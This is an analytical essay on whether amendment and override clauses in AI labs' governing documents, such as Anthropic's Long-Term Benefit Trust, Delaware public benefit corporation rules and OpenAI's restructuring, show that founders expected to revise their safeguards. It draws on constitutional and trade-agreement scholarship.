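# Amendment and override clauses in AI lab governance: do they show that revision was expected from the start?

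## The documents that bind an AI lab and how they can ordinarily be changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written a public mission into their legal structure. Anthropic is a for-profit company, and a separate trust whose members have no financial stake in it elects a majority of its board. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, later took on investors through a "capped-profit" hybrid, and now runs its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. The documents behind both arrangements include rules for changing them, and some of those rules let one party alter a safeguard without the consent of the body that holds it. Judging whether such clauses show that the founders expected from the start to revise their own safeguards requires first knowing what the law would have allowed if the founders had written nothing.

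How much legal form matters is disputed. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three favor money when it conflicts with their mission, whatever their structure. She may well be right about their conduct, and a company can drift toward profit without amending its governing documents. Formal amendment is a narrower subject but easier to study, because it leaves a text and usually a date.

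### What each document binds

The founding document of a Delaware corporation is its certificate of incorporation, which the founders file with the state. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of stock and which directors each class elects. It binds the company, the directors and every stockholder, including those who buy shares later. If the board violates it, a stockholder can sue. Anyone can get a copy from the state. Willison (2026) found Anthropic's certificates in an online folder that Zach Stein-Perlman had shared after obtaining them from Delaware.

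Bylaws cover how the company is run, including meetings, notice and officers. They rank below the certificate of incorporation, so a bylaw that conflicts with the certificate has no force. Under Section 109 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, stockholders can amend the bylaws. The certificate may give the board the same power but can't take it away from the stockholders.

Stockholder agreements are contracts. They bind only the people who signed them, and ordinarily only those people can enforce them. They are also often private, which makes it harder to work out who controls a lab. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes that Anthropic has published neither its investors' rights agreement nor the agreement that governs its trust. An earlier version of Anthropic's publicly filed certificate required approval from either 61% of the directors or one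 investor-elected director for certain decisions, but the list of those decisions was in a separate, unpublished agreement.

Published policies have the weakest legal footing. They include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the training and release of more capable models to safety measures, and OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which despite its name is a statement of principles on a website and not the company's certificate of incorporation. Lévesque quotes the Charter's line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but companies don't ordinarily create a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, by publishing a sentence. Management can revise a policy when it likes unless some other rule gives another body a say, and even then that body's role may be limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's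 policy under which the company's trust is "consulted on policy changes", which does not give it a veto. Regulators or customers might have a claim if a company misdescribes its own practice, but they have no vote on the policy.

### Amending a Delaware certificate

Anthropic and OpenAI are both organized under Delaware law. Section 242 of the General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out how a corporation can amend its certificate of incorporation. In a company with stockholders, the board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, then puts it to a stockholder vote. A majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must approve it. The company then files the amendment with the state, and it takes effect.

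The amendment needs a majority of all outstanding voting shares, not just of those represented at the meeting. If a company has 100 million voting shares and holders of 60 million take part, the amendment needs more than 50 million votes in favor, rather than more than 30 million, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Name changes and some stock splits are exceptions that need no stockholder vote. The board can also reserve the right to drop an amendment after stockholders approve it but before it takes effect.

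A certificate is therefore not a "forever" contract, as Open Casebook puts it, but the board must initiate any amendment and stockholders must approve it. At an AI lab, this gives whoever elects most of the board considerable influence over whether an amendment reaches a vote. In October 2026, by loops' count, Anthropic's trust had the right to fill four of the company's seven board seats, one of them vacant. This doesn't give the trust a formal veto, because directors owe their duties to the company and don't take orders from whoever chose them.

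A corporation can amend almost anything in its certificate. Section 242 expressly covers changes to its "powers and purposes", including a public mission. The main limit is that the new text must be something that could lawfully appear in an original certificate.

Some changes also need a class vote, meaning separate approval by a majority of one class of stock. The statute requires this vote when an amendment would adversely change that class's own "powers, preferences, or special rights", even if the stock otherwise has no vote. Certain changes to the number or par value of a class's shares also require it. Anthropic's trust is the only holder of Class T, a special class of stock with the power to elect directors. An ordinary amendment stripping Class T of that power would need the class's approval, so by default the trust could veto it.

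The protection is narrow, though. Fox Corporation has one class of stock with votes and another, Class A, with almost none. In 2022 its board proposed shielding the company's officers from damages for carelessness in their duties, and Class A holders argued that they were entitled to a separate vote because they would lose a right to sue. The Supreme Court of Delaware (2024) disagreed, holding that the ability to sue comes with the company's stock in general and isn't a special right of Class A. By that reasoning, rewording a company's public purpose would probably not trigger a class vote for the holder of Class T either, since the purpose isn't specific to any class.

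Founders who want to make something harder to change can require a supermajority, meaning a vote larger than a bare majority. Section 102(b)(4), which the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) reprints, allows a certificate to require a larger vote of stock or of directors than the statute does, for any corporate action. Under Section 242(b)(4), only the same greater vote can alter or repeal a provision that requires it. Without that rule, a bare majority could delete an 85% requirement for changing the mission and then change the mission. Founders can thus entrench a mission at 85% with about one sentence of drafting, and anyone forming a Delaware company has long been able to do so. The Delaware Code treats board votes similarly, with a majority of the directors present deciding unless the certificate or bylaws require more.

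This protection applies to supermajority rules in the certificate. If a supermajority rule is in a stockholder agreement or a trust agreement, that agreement's own amendment terms determine how easily it can be changed.

The state can change the rules as well. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court treated a college's charter as a contract that a state legislature could not rewrite, and states responded by reserving the power to do so in advance. Delaware does this in Section 394 of its General Corporation Law, which lets the legislature amend or repeal the law and makes the law and its amendments part of every corporation's certificate of incorporation. A founder who relies on a default rule is therefore relying on the legislature not to change it, and Delaware's legislature has changed the default rules for public benefit corporations.

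### Public benefit corporations and the vote to leave

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware created the form in 2013, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company use it.

The duty to balance is binding but weak. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director satisfies it with any informed, disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the mission's intended beneficiaries, so if the stated benefit is to humanity, that does not give members of the public a right to sue. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the duty. In a private company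 worth $100 billion, that is a stake of about $2 billion. Once a company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic, whose *Form S-1* (2026) made a public offering possible in October 2026, would come under this lower threshold once its shares are listed. The company must also report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it must give the public a copy only if its certificate or bylaws require it.

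When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it wrote that public benefit status legally permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. Anthropic created the trust to address that lack of accountability.

Leaving public benefit corporation status has become much easier since 2013. The original act, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, required approval from two-thirds of the outstanding shares of every class, including classes with no other voting rights. Holders of just over a third of any class could therefore block an exit. Amending the stated public benefit required the same vote, so a company couldn't keep the status and weaken its mission by ordinary majority. Adopting the status required even more support, 90% of every class.

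Two rounds of amendments loosened these restrictions. In 2015, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Amendments to the DGCL* (2015), the legislature made it easier both to become a public benefit corporation and to stop being one. Becoming one now required two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote, with no separate count for each class, as the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows. The 2020 bill lowered the vote from two-thirds to a simple majority for both changes, although the title of the law firm Potter Anderson's note, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), mentions only the first. The new rule took effect when the governor signed the bill on July 16, 2020, with no exception for companies that had adopted the form under the old rule. A company that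 had relied on the statute's two-thirds requirement, without writing a larger vote into its own certificate, lost that protection without a vote of its stockholders.

A public benefit corporation can now drop that status or reword its mission by an ordinary amendment under Section 242. Anthropic has reworded its mission. Willison compared its certificates and found that the earliest, from 2021, committed the company to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later ones up to 2024 have "for the long term benefit of humanity". Under the 2013 act, that change would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of stock. By 2021 the statute required only the ordinary majority, plus any further requirements in Anthropic's own certificate.

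The case of Elon Musk's AI company xAI suggests that a stricter exit vote doesn't guarantee much either. Peterson reported in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* that the company had organized in Nevada as a for-profit benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. Nevada's exit rule looks a lot like Delaware's original one. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter requires at least two-thirds of the votes of each class or series, and every class can vote regardless of what the articles of incorporation say.

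xAI dropped the status anyway, in May 2024, about a year after its founding. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, relaying a CNBC report based on state records, adds that the company had never delivered the annual benefit reports that Nevada requires. Hardly anyone noticed the change. A year later Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation, and Fortune (2025) still listed it as one. (The company has since merged with SpaceX and become SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported.) A two-thirds rule protects a mission only if more than a third of some class wants to keep it. In a young company where a founder and a few friendly investors hold most of the stock, that may be nobody.

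### Purpose trusts

In an ordinary trust, someone gives property to trustees, who manage it for beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can take the trustees to court. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and its trustees hold property to advance a stated aim. Delaware allows this even when the aim isn't charitable. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust. It holds Class T stock, and its purpose matches the company's.

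Because the trust has no beneficiaries, someone else has to be able to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explains how Anthropic dealt with this. Delaware's purpose trust statute lets a trust agreement say who can enforce it, and Anthropic's agreement authorizes the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees must weigh these parties' financial interests against the public's interests, so if the trustees neglected the public, those with a clear right to complain would be the least likely to object.

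How a purpose trust can be changed depends first on its trust agreement, because Delaware law gives wide effect to the agreement's terms. If the agreement has no amendment clause, general trust law allows changes mainly by court order or with the consent of everyone who has an interest in the trust. That consent is hard to get when there are no beneficiaries to give it. Drafters of purpose trusts therefore have a practical reason to include an amendment clause, even if they hope never to use it.

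Anthropic's lawyers included an override clause. Morley and colleagues describe some ways of changing the Trust that need the trustees' agreement, and one that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it alone. They write that the same procedures apply to the certificate, the trust agreement and the related contracts. But loops found no provision in the certificate in force in October 2026 for other stockholders to override the Trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. If that's right, Anthropic's most important override clause is in a document that outsiders can't read.

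### Nonprofits and the attorney general

The amendment process differs for a nonprofit mainly because it has no stockholders. Delaware treats most nonprofits as "nonstock" corporations. Their founding document, like that of a Delaware business, is called a certificate of incorporation, though many other states use the term "articles". Under Section 242(b)(3) of the Delaware Code, the governing body proposes an amendment and can adopt it with the votes of a majority of all the governing body's members. No one else has to approve it unless the certificate gives the nonprofit's own members a vote. By default, the directors of a Delaware nonprofit can therefore rewrite its purpose by themselves, which the directors of a Delaware business normally can't do.

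The state attorney general is the outside check. A charity holds its assets for the public, which is too scattered to sue on its own behalf, so the law gives her that job. Amending the certificate doesn't generally free a board to spend the charity's existing assets on a different purpose, and an attorney general can sue if it tries. Section 242 doesn't require her signature on an amendment, but the prospect of a lawsuit gives a board good reason to negotiate with her first.

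OpenAI's restructuring followed this pattern. Fortune reported that former employees and other charities petitioned the attorneys general of Delaware and California to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose and block the plan. Delaware's attorney general had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI is based there. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described "a long and intensive negotiation" that had ended in commitments from the company (Delaware News, 2025).

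The Delaware Code also bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a public benefit corporation, and has done so in some form since 2013. OpenAI's board could not have used such a merger to combine the charity with the business, however large its majority.

| Document | Default route for change | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Board resolution, then a majority of outstanding voting stock, plus a class vote if the change harms a class's own rights | Directors and stockholders, by voting no; an affected class; stockholders in court |
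| Public benefit status or purpose | In Delaware since 2020, the same as any certificate amendment; in Nevada, two-thirds of every class or series | Stockholders, by voting no; the intended beneficiaries have no say |
| Bylaws | Stockholder vote, or a board vote if the certificate allows it | Stockholders |
| Stockholder agreement | Whatever the agreement provides; otherwise the consent of all parties | The parties |
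| Purpose trust agreement | Whatever the agreement provides; otherwise the consent of everyone with an interest, or a court order | The trustees and anyone the agreement authorizes to enforce it |
| Nonprofit certificate | A majority of all directors, unless the certificate gives members a vote | The state attorney general; members, if they have a vote |
| Published policy | A decision by the company | Nobody by vote; possibly regulators or customers, if the company misleads them |

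## The difference between a rule that can be changed and one expected to change

The lawyers who drafted the documents described above knew that each one could be changed, but that doesn't show that anyone expected changes. A critic who says that a lab's founders "left themselves a way out" could mean any of four things.

### Four claims about revision

The weakest claim is that revision was possible, meaning that a person or group could lawfully have changed the rule. Drafters foresee a revision if they have considered that it might happen. They expect it if they think it more likely than not, and intend it if they mean to bring it about.

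Zachary Elkins, a political scientist who studies how long constitutions last, compared constitutions with marriages on the blog I-CONnect. People enter both as if they will last indefinitely, while knowing that many fail. Divorce is legal, so it is possible even for a couple who have never thought about it. A couple who sign a prenuptial agreement have foreseen divorce in some detail, including who keeps the apartment, but may still put the chance at 5%. A man on his fourth marriage might expect another divorce without intending one, and go to counseling every week to prevent it. Someone who marries for a residence permit and has already picked a date for the divorce intends it.

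The ranking isn't perfectly strict, because people sometimes intend things they doubt they can achieve. A founder might plan to loosen a rule and think he will probably lose the vote. Expectations also vary by person and by provision. A company's founders, lawyers and investors can expect different things from the same clause, and a drafter who expects to correct the notice periods may never imagine dropping the mission.

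Each of the four claims is compatible with the rule being binding. Suppose that changing a company's mission takes 85% of the stock. Investors who hold 80% and want to remove the mission are as bound by it as they would be if the company had no amendment clause. If they buy another 5%, they can remove it. A rule that can be changed still binds anyone who can't currently meet the requirements for changing it, so it can bind one group but not another, or bind a group this year but not next year.

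### Kinds of exit and how hard they are to use

An amendment changes a document's text through the procedure the document sets out. An override changes or sets aside a safeguard without the consent of the body that holds it, as when stockholders alter a trust over its trustees' objections. In a waiver, whoever could enforce a rule agrees not to on some occasion, and the text stays the same. For example, a landlord may accept one month's rent late without changing the lease.

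Expiry ends a rule without anyone having to act. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after nineteen years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) explains that this was his estimate of how long it took for most of the adults alive at any one time to die. In a conversion, an organization moves into a legal form where the old rule no longer applies, as xAI did when it stopped being a benefit corporation.

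The remaining kind of exit is discretion over a key term, where the rule and its legal form stay the same but somebody decides what a word means. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency if it faced a "fundamental disequilibrium". Rosendorff and Milner (2001) report in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that even economists couldn't agree on what that meant, and that countries used the exit often. This kind of exit is the hardest for outsiders to spot because there is no amended text to find.

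Amendment and override clauses can differ in who can start the process, what vote it takes, who has a veto, how long everyone must wait, and who will find out. These features interact. If a change requires 85% of the vote, for instance, anyone holding more than 15% can veto it, whether or not the document mentions a veto.

Turning the answers into a single score is difficult. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) reviews several attempts to rank constitutions by how hard they are to amend. Some researchers looked mainly at the size of the required majority, others at the number of bodies that must agree, and others at delays. Their rankings often disagree, and only three pairs of rankings had a correlation above 0.5.

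An amendment hurdle can also work differently from how its designers planned. Greece requires two parliaments to take part in any constitutional amendment, with a general election in between, so that voters have a say. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, report that Greeks vote on the parties' general programs and the proposed amendment normally plays no part. The election mostly just lengthens the process. Britain has no special amendment procedure, but its politicians' self-restraint still makes constitutional change hard.

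### Ulysses and the rowers

A precommitment is a restriction that people place on their own future choices to resist a later temptation or pressure. In the standard example, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding around this episode, and many writers have described constitutions as precommitments. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) examines the traditional view that people precommit while calm to prevent decisions they would make under the influence of strong emotion.

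Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to demand a change of orders when he heard the Sirens. Founders who take a mission seriously will likewise think hard about how someone might abandon it, so evidence that they foresaw this isn't a sign of weak commitment. Ulysses's plan also included his release once the ship had passed the island. It worked because the crew controlled when to untie him and couldn't hear the song.

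Elster later had second thoughts about applying this to politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, with the remark that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The book's chapter on constitutions begins with the older view and Spinoza's example of Persian kings, whose subjects worshipped them as gods but who could not repeal established laws. Such a king may be living under laws he had no part in making.

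Seip's remark applies well to companies, since founders who write an 85% rule are largely binding later investors and their own successors. If the people most exposed to a temptation can also lift the rule against it, they can free themselves just when the rule is meant to restrain them.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The crew could tell easily because they knew what the Sirens did to sailors. A company's founders have less information. Investors who want to change a safety rule five years later may be giving in to commercial pressure, or they may have learned that the rule was a mistake. Drafters can't write a clause that allows only wise amendments, so they use delays, large majorities and vetoes as rough substitutes. A delay gives people time to calm down and reconsider, and a veto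 helps most if its holder has nothing to gain from the change.

### Two constitutions

Article V of the US Constitution sets out how to amend it, so its drafters foresaw revision. James Madison wanted to avoid making amendment too easy, but also to avoid "that extreme difficulty, which might perpetuate its discovered faults" (quoted in a book review on Bunk). The evidence goes further for the first ten amendments, the Bill of Rights. They fulfilled a promise to skeptical ratifiers, according to *Explaining the Rarity of Constitutional Amendments* (Dorf on Law, 2015), so some of the founders intended them from the outset.

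What they expected after that is much less clear. Americans have adopted only 17 more amendments. By Dorf on Law's count they came about once every 13 years, both in the period up to 1937 and in the 78 years after it. *A Moment for Pragmatism*, in the Michigan Law Review, suggests that the founders may not have foreseen so few. There were 13 states at the time, and letting three-quarters of them approve an amendment was a relaxation of the previous rule, which required all of them. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, argues that the Constitution has been effectively unamendable since 1971, and she puts much of the blame on political polarization. (The states completed one amendment in 1992, but Congress had proposed it in 1789.)

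The US Constitution has become harder to amend, even though the text of Article V hasn't changed. In 1789 four states could block an amendment. Now it takes 13, but those 13 are easier to find because the parties agree on so little. Similarly, when a company issues voting shares to new investors, a fixed percentage in its amendment clause can become easier or harder to reach, depending on who buys them.

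The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, adopted for West Germany in 1949, allows most amendments by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But Article 79 forbids any amendment that would affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. By contrast, *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that Article V of the US Constitution tests only whether an amendment followed the right procedure, so an amendment could change any principle.

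| | US Constitution, Article V | German Basic Law, Article 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention that two-thirds of the states request | The government or members of either chamber |
| Vote to adopt | Three-quarters of the states | Two-thirds of both chambers |
| Who can block | Any 13 of the 50 states; a single state, if it would lose its equal vote in the Senate | Just over a third of either chamber |
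| Required delay | None | None |
| Publicity | Open votes in many states | The amendment must expressly change the text |
| Out of reach | Nothing permanently | The protected principles |

An unamendable clause is weaker evidence than it looks that drafters didn't expect revision. Germany's Basic Law has one, even though its drafters expected Germans to replace the whole document. According to Military Wiki, they avoided the German word for "constitution" because they saw the Basic Law as an interim arrangement and thought a reunified Germany would adopt a proper constitution. Article 146 provided for this. When Germany reunified in 1990, it kept the Basic Law with some changes, and the replacement the drafters intended still hasn't happened.

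Germany has often amended the Basic Law outside its protected principles. Tschentscher (2013), in *The Basic Law (Grundgesetz) 2012*, counts 59 amendments by July 2012, almost one a year. The United States has adopted 27 in well over two centuries. Yet *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes a ranking that puts both constitutions in the group that is hardest to amend. It would have been hard to predict such different histories from the formal hurdles alone.

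### Costly escape clauses in trade agreements

The GATT, a 1940s trade agreement that is now part of the World Trade Organization system, allows a country to temporarily go back on a tariff promise if imports are seriously injuring one of its industries. Under the original rules, the country had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner used a mathematical model to explain why governments would put an escape clause in an agreement meant to stop them from raising trade barriers.

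Two identical countries trade a single good over many periods. Each government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of its own firm, and the weight it gives to those profits varies unpredictably with political pressure. The countries face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both do better with low barriers than with high ones, but each does best in the short run by raising its barriers while the other keeps its own low. The short-run gain from doing this, B, is small in most periods and very large in a few.

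Without an escape clause, each country deters cheating by threatening to end cooperation forever. This works only if governments care enough about the future. The model measures this with a discount factor, the present value of one unit of benefit in the next period, which must be greater than

max B / (P − N + max B)

where P is the expected payoff per period when both cooperate and N the expected payoff when neither does. If the largest possible temptation is 6 and cooperation is worth 2 more per period than a trade war, the discount factor has to exceed 6/8, or 0.75. With less patient governments, the agreement lasts only until the first really bad shock.

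The agreement can also include a clause that lets a government raise its barriers for one period if it publicly pays a cost, k. K is the highest cost at which paying and staying in the agreement is no worse than leaving it for good. If K is 10 and k is 4, a government facing a temptation of 2 keeps its promise. One facing a temptation of 7 pays the 4, protects its industry for a period, and then goes back to cooperating. If k were 15, a government facing a temptation of 20 would quit permanently, because using the clause would cost more than the agreement was worth to it. If k were close to zero, governments would use the clause all the time, and the agreement would survive without achieving much.

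However impatient the governments are, there is some cost of using the clause that keeps them cooperating. Rosendorff and Milner also show that with the right cost, both countries do at least as well as they would without the clause, and they argue that governments will sign an agreement that includes one more readily. The drafters in this model expect someone to use the clause eventually, and they include it because they want the agreement to last.

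The evidence in the paper is mostly about how often countries used different exits. They invoked the GATT's escape clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used antidumping duties, a less burdensome way to protect an industry, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. In the trade round that created the World Trade Organization, governments dropped the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape, partly to draw countries back from the alternatives. This evidence supports the claim that how burdensome an exit is affects how often countries use it. It is weaker support for the claim that the clause preserved the agreement, because there was no GATT without the clause for comparison. The two countries in the model are also identical, and Rosendorff and Milner left unequal partners for later work. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and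 the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, studied the same design problem with private information, where only the government itself knows how much pressure it is under.

The argument applies only partly to companies. In the model, a party that exits pays each time, everyone can see it pay, and the old rule then comes back into force. Stockholders may find it hard to gather a supermajority, but once they have the votes, they pay nothing to the people the rule protected, and the amendment is permanent. The trading partners also tolerate each other's exits because each may need one later, while the public that a lab's mission is meant to benefit gets nothing similar in return.

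### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton looked for the effect of amendment rules in the histories of constitutions. They identified 792 constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and a new constitution had about a 19% chance of lasting 50 years. In *Made to Be Broken*, Leviton interviewed the constitutional scholar Richard Albert, who said that constitutions in democracies last longer, 43 years on average.

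Elkins and colleagues count a change as an amendment if it follows the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if it doesn't. They suggest that a leader who runs into a constitutional limit can obey it, change or reinterpret it, or get rid of the constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from seeking reelection in 1938, and in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina also wanted another term, but they could get their constitutions amended, and the constitutions survived.

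To test whether easier amendment generally helps constitutions survive, the researchers first estimated how each feature of an amendment procedure, such as the required majority or the number of bodies involved, affected the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then calculated how likely amendment would be under each constitution's procedure if other conditions were average. They added this measure of ease to a statistical model of constitutional survival that also included coups, lost wars, ethnic divisions and other risks.

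A constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* reports a similar pattern in Latin America, where countries were more likely to replace their constitutions when politicians couldn't adapt them by amendment or judicial interpretation. An extreme case from Albert's interview is the 1669 constitution of Carolina, which he attributes to John Locke. It allowed no amendments and didn't last.

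These numbers should be treated with some caution because the ease of amendment is itself an estimate, and the researchers filled in missing data with averages. Countries also don't choose their amendment rules at random. A country where politicians trust each other may both adopt an easier procedure and have less reason to replace its constitution.

A bigger problem for an AI lab is that the study measures whether the document survives. Brazil's constitution counts as a survivor even though the president removed the limit that stood in his way. By this measure, a company that deleted its mission in year three but kept its certificate of incorporation for 50 years would be a success. Amendments usually change much less than that. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, Elkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between versions before and after a year with amendments, against 0.53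 between old constitutions and their replacements. But a mission can be one sentence long, so a certificate that lost it would still be almost identical to the old one.

Two of the three researchers later doubted how much the formal rules matter. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that a country's "amendment culture", its general attitude to changing the constitution, predicted amendments better than the procedure did. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Tsebelis objects that this only measures past amendments, and that including it in the analysis hides the effect of the rules.

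Tsebelis built his own index of amendment difficulty for 94 democracies and gave more weight to important amendments than to trivial ones. Countries with strict rules made few significant changes. Among countries with easy rules, some made many and others hardly any.

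## When a clause is evidence of what its drafters expected

Researchers can't count what drafters expected the way they can count a country's constitutional amendments. With an AI lab, outsiders usually have to infer those expectations from the text. The argument is roughly that because the founders gave someone the power to change a safeguard, they must have expected someone to change it. This argument needs at least four premises.

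1. The drafters understood what the clause did.
2. If they had wanted the safeguard to be permanent, they would have left the clause out or made it harder to use.
3. A harder version was available, both legally and commercially.
4. The clause reflects what the founders wanted, and not only what their investors or lawyers wanted.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the founders preferred a changeable rule. People often prefer one without expecting to change it, like the couple with the prenuptial agreement. A clause can at most make one account of the founders' expectations more likely than another, and how much more likely depends on how well the premises hold for that clause.

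### Terms that nobody intended

The best reason to doubt that drafters understand everything they write comes from government bonds. Virtually every modern one includes a pari passu clause, a promise that the bonds will rank equally with the government's other unsecured debts. The clause has an obvious use in a company's bonds, because if the company goes bankrupt, creditors of equal rank get equal shares of whatever is left. But nobody can liquidate a country, and lawyers have long admitted that they don't really know what the clause means in a government's bonds.

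In 1996 Peru agreed new terms with some of its creditors. Elliott Associates, a fund that had bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount, refused the deal and went to court in Brussels. It argued that the clause barred Peru from paying the other creditors without also paying Elliott its share. Elliott won an order that could have forced Peru to default on its new debt, and Peru settled.

Most lawyers in the market thought the court had misread the clause, and they could have reworded it in their next contract. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2013) reports that the drafters of more than 90% of later contracts made no attempt to clarify it. Gulati and Scott blame much of this on large law firms' need to handle a high volume of deals. The book's opening chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, quotes a lawyer whose firm had software that let a junior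 associate produce a contract in three and a half minutes.

*Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* (Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, 2010) checked lawyers' stories about the clause's origin against bond contracts spanning almost 200 years and found that none adequately explained it. The stories came from interviews with over 200 lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris. When asked why the clause hadn't changed after the Peru case, virtually all of the two dozen or so most senior lawyers answered with a story about where it came from. The most popular was that the clause stopped governments from setting aside particular revenues for favored lenders, as Greece did in 1914 when it promised bondholders the customs receipts of two ports. Others said that lawyers had copied the clause from corporate bonds in the late 1980s without thinking. The failure of these stories makes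 it less likely that the senior lawyers knew what the clause was for and saw no need to explain.

Weidemaier and colleagues also found that lawyers often tailored the same contracts to particular deals, which is evidence against blind copying. They concluded that the senior lawyers' stories made their profession look more careless than it was.

A court ruling against Argentina later made it possible to test whether differences in wording reflect a choice. By 2011 the clause existed in at least four versions. Argentina's ranked its bonds equally "in right of payment", and US courts gave those extra words great weight when they ruled that Argentina owed proportional payments to all its bondholders, including those who had refused to join its debt restructuring. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, reasoned that governments that had chosen their versions deliberately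 would either keep them or find new wording to restore the differences. If the versions were accidents of copying and tinkering, governments would drop them and return to the oldest one. The researchers collected 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. The wording changed slowly, and when it did change the market settled on a single version, which fits the accident theory better.

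The test isn't conclusive, because a government that had deliberately chosen "in right of payment" might also drop it once a court had made it dangerous. In a blog post also titled *Variation in Boilerplate*, Gulati (2017) points readers to opposing work by Marcel Kahan and Shmuel Leshem, who argue that different wordings reflect different bargains and that what lawyers tell academic interviewers is "cheap talk". Gulati admits to being biased on the question.

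Lawyers also copy clauses in contracts other than government bonds. Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati (2025) interviewed more than 170 senior lawyers who worked on mergers, government bonds and loans to indebted companies. In *The Form Knows Best*, they suggest that many contract provisions are best understood as historical leftovers. An ordinary amendment clause in a certificate of incorporation could easily be one of these. Anthropic's override clause is much less likely to be one, since no lawyer had a standard form for a trust that elects an AI company's board. Morley and colleagues, who helped draft it, call the Trust novel and describe the override as "a kind of failsafe", so they plainly understood what it did.

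### What leaving the clause out would have done

A Delaware company can amend its certificate of incorporation just as easily without an amendment clause as with one. Under Section 102(c) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a certificate doesn't have to list powers that the statute already gives the company, such as the power to amend. Nearly every certificate includes the clause anyway, so its presence is almost no evidence of what anyone expected.

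A clause that departs from the default is better evidence of what its drafters expected. A Delaware corporation lasts forever unless its certificate sets an end date, so the words "perpetual existence" are no evidence of the founders' hopes, but an end date would be strong evidence. *Consequential Damages Clauses* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how law students are taught that the law supplies serviceable standard terms, which sophisticated parties replace when they want to divide the risks differently. Mutual fund filings offer some evidence that departures are informative outside contracts too. *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* covers more than 23,000 of these filings from 2011 to 2022. Funds reused roughly 80% of the language about their strategies and risks from one year to the next, but changes to their usual wording carried real information.

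Anthropic's override departs from the default, under which the Trust could have vetoed the loss of its power to elect directors. Founders who wanted the Trust to be close to permanent could have left the override out, so including it is much stronger evidence that they expected revision than an ordinary amendment clause would be.

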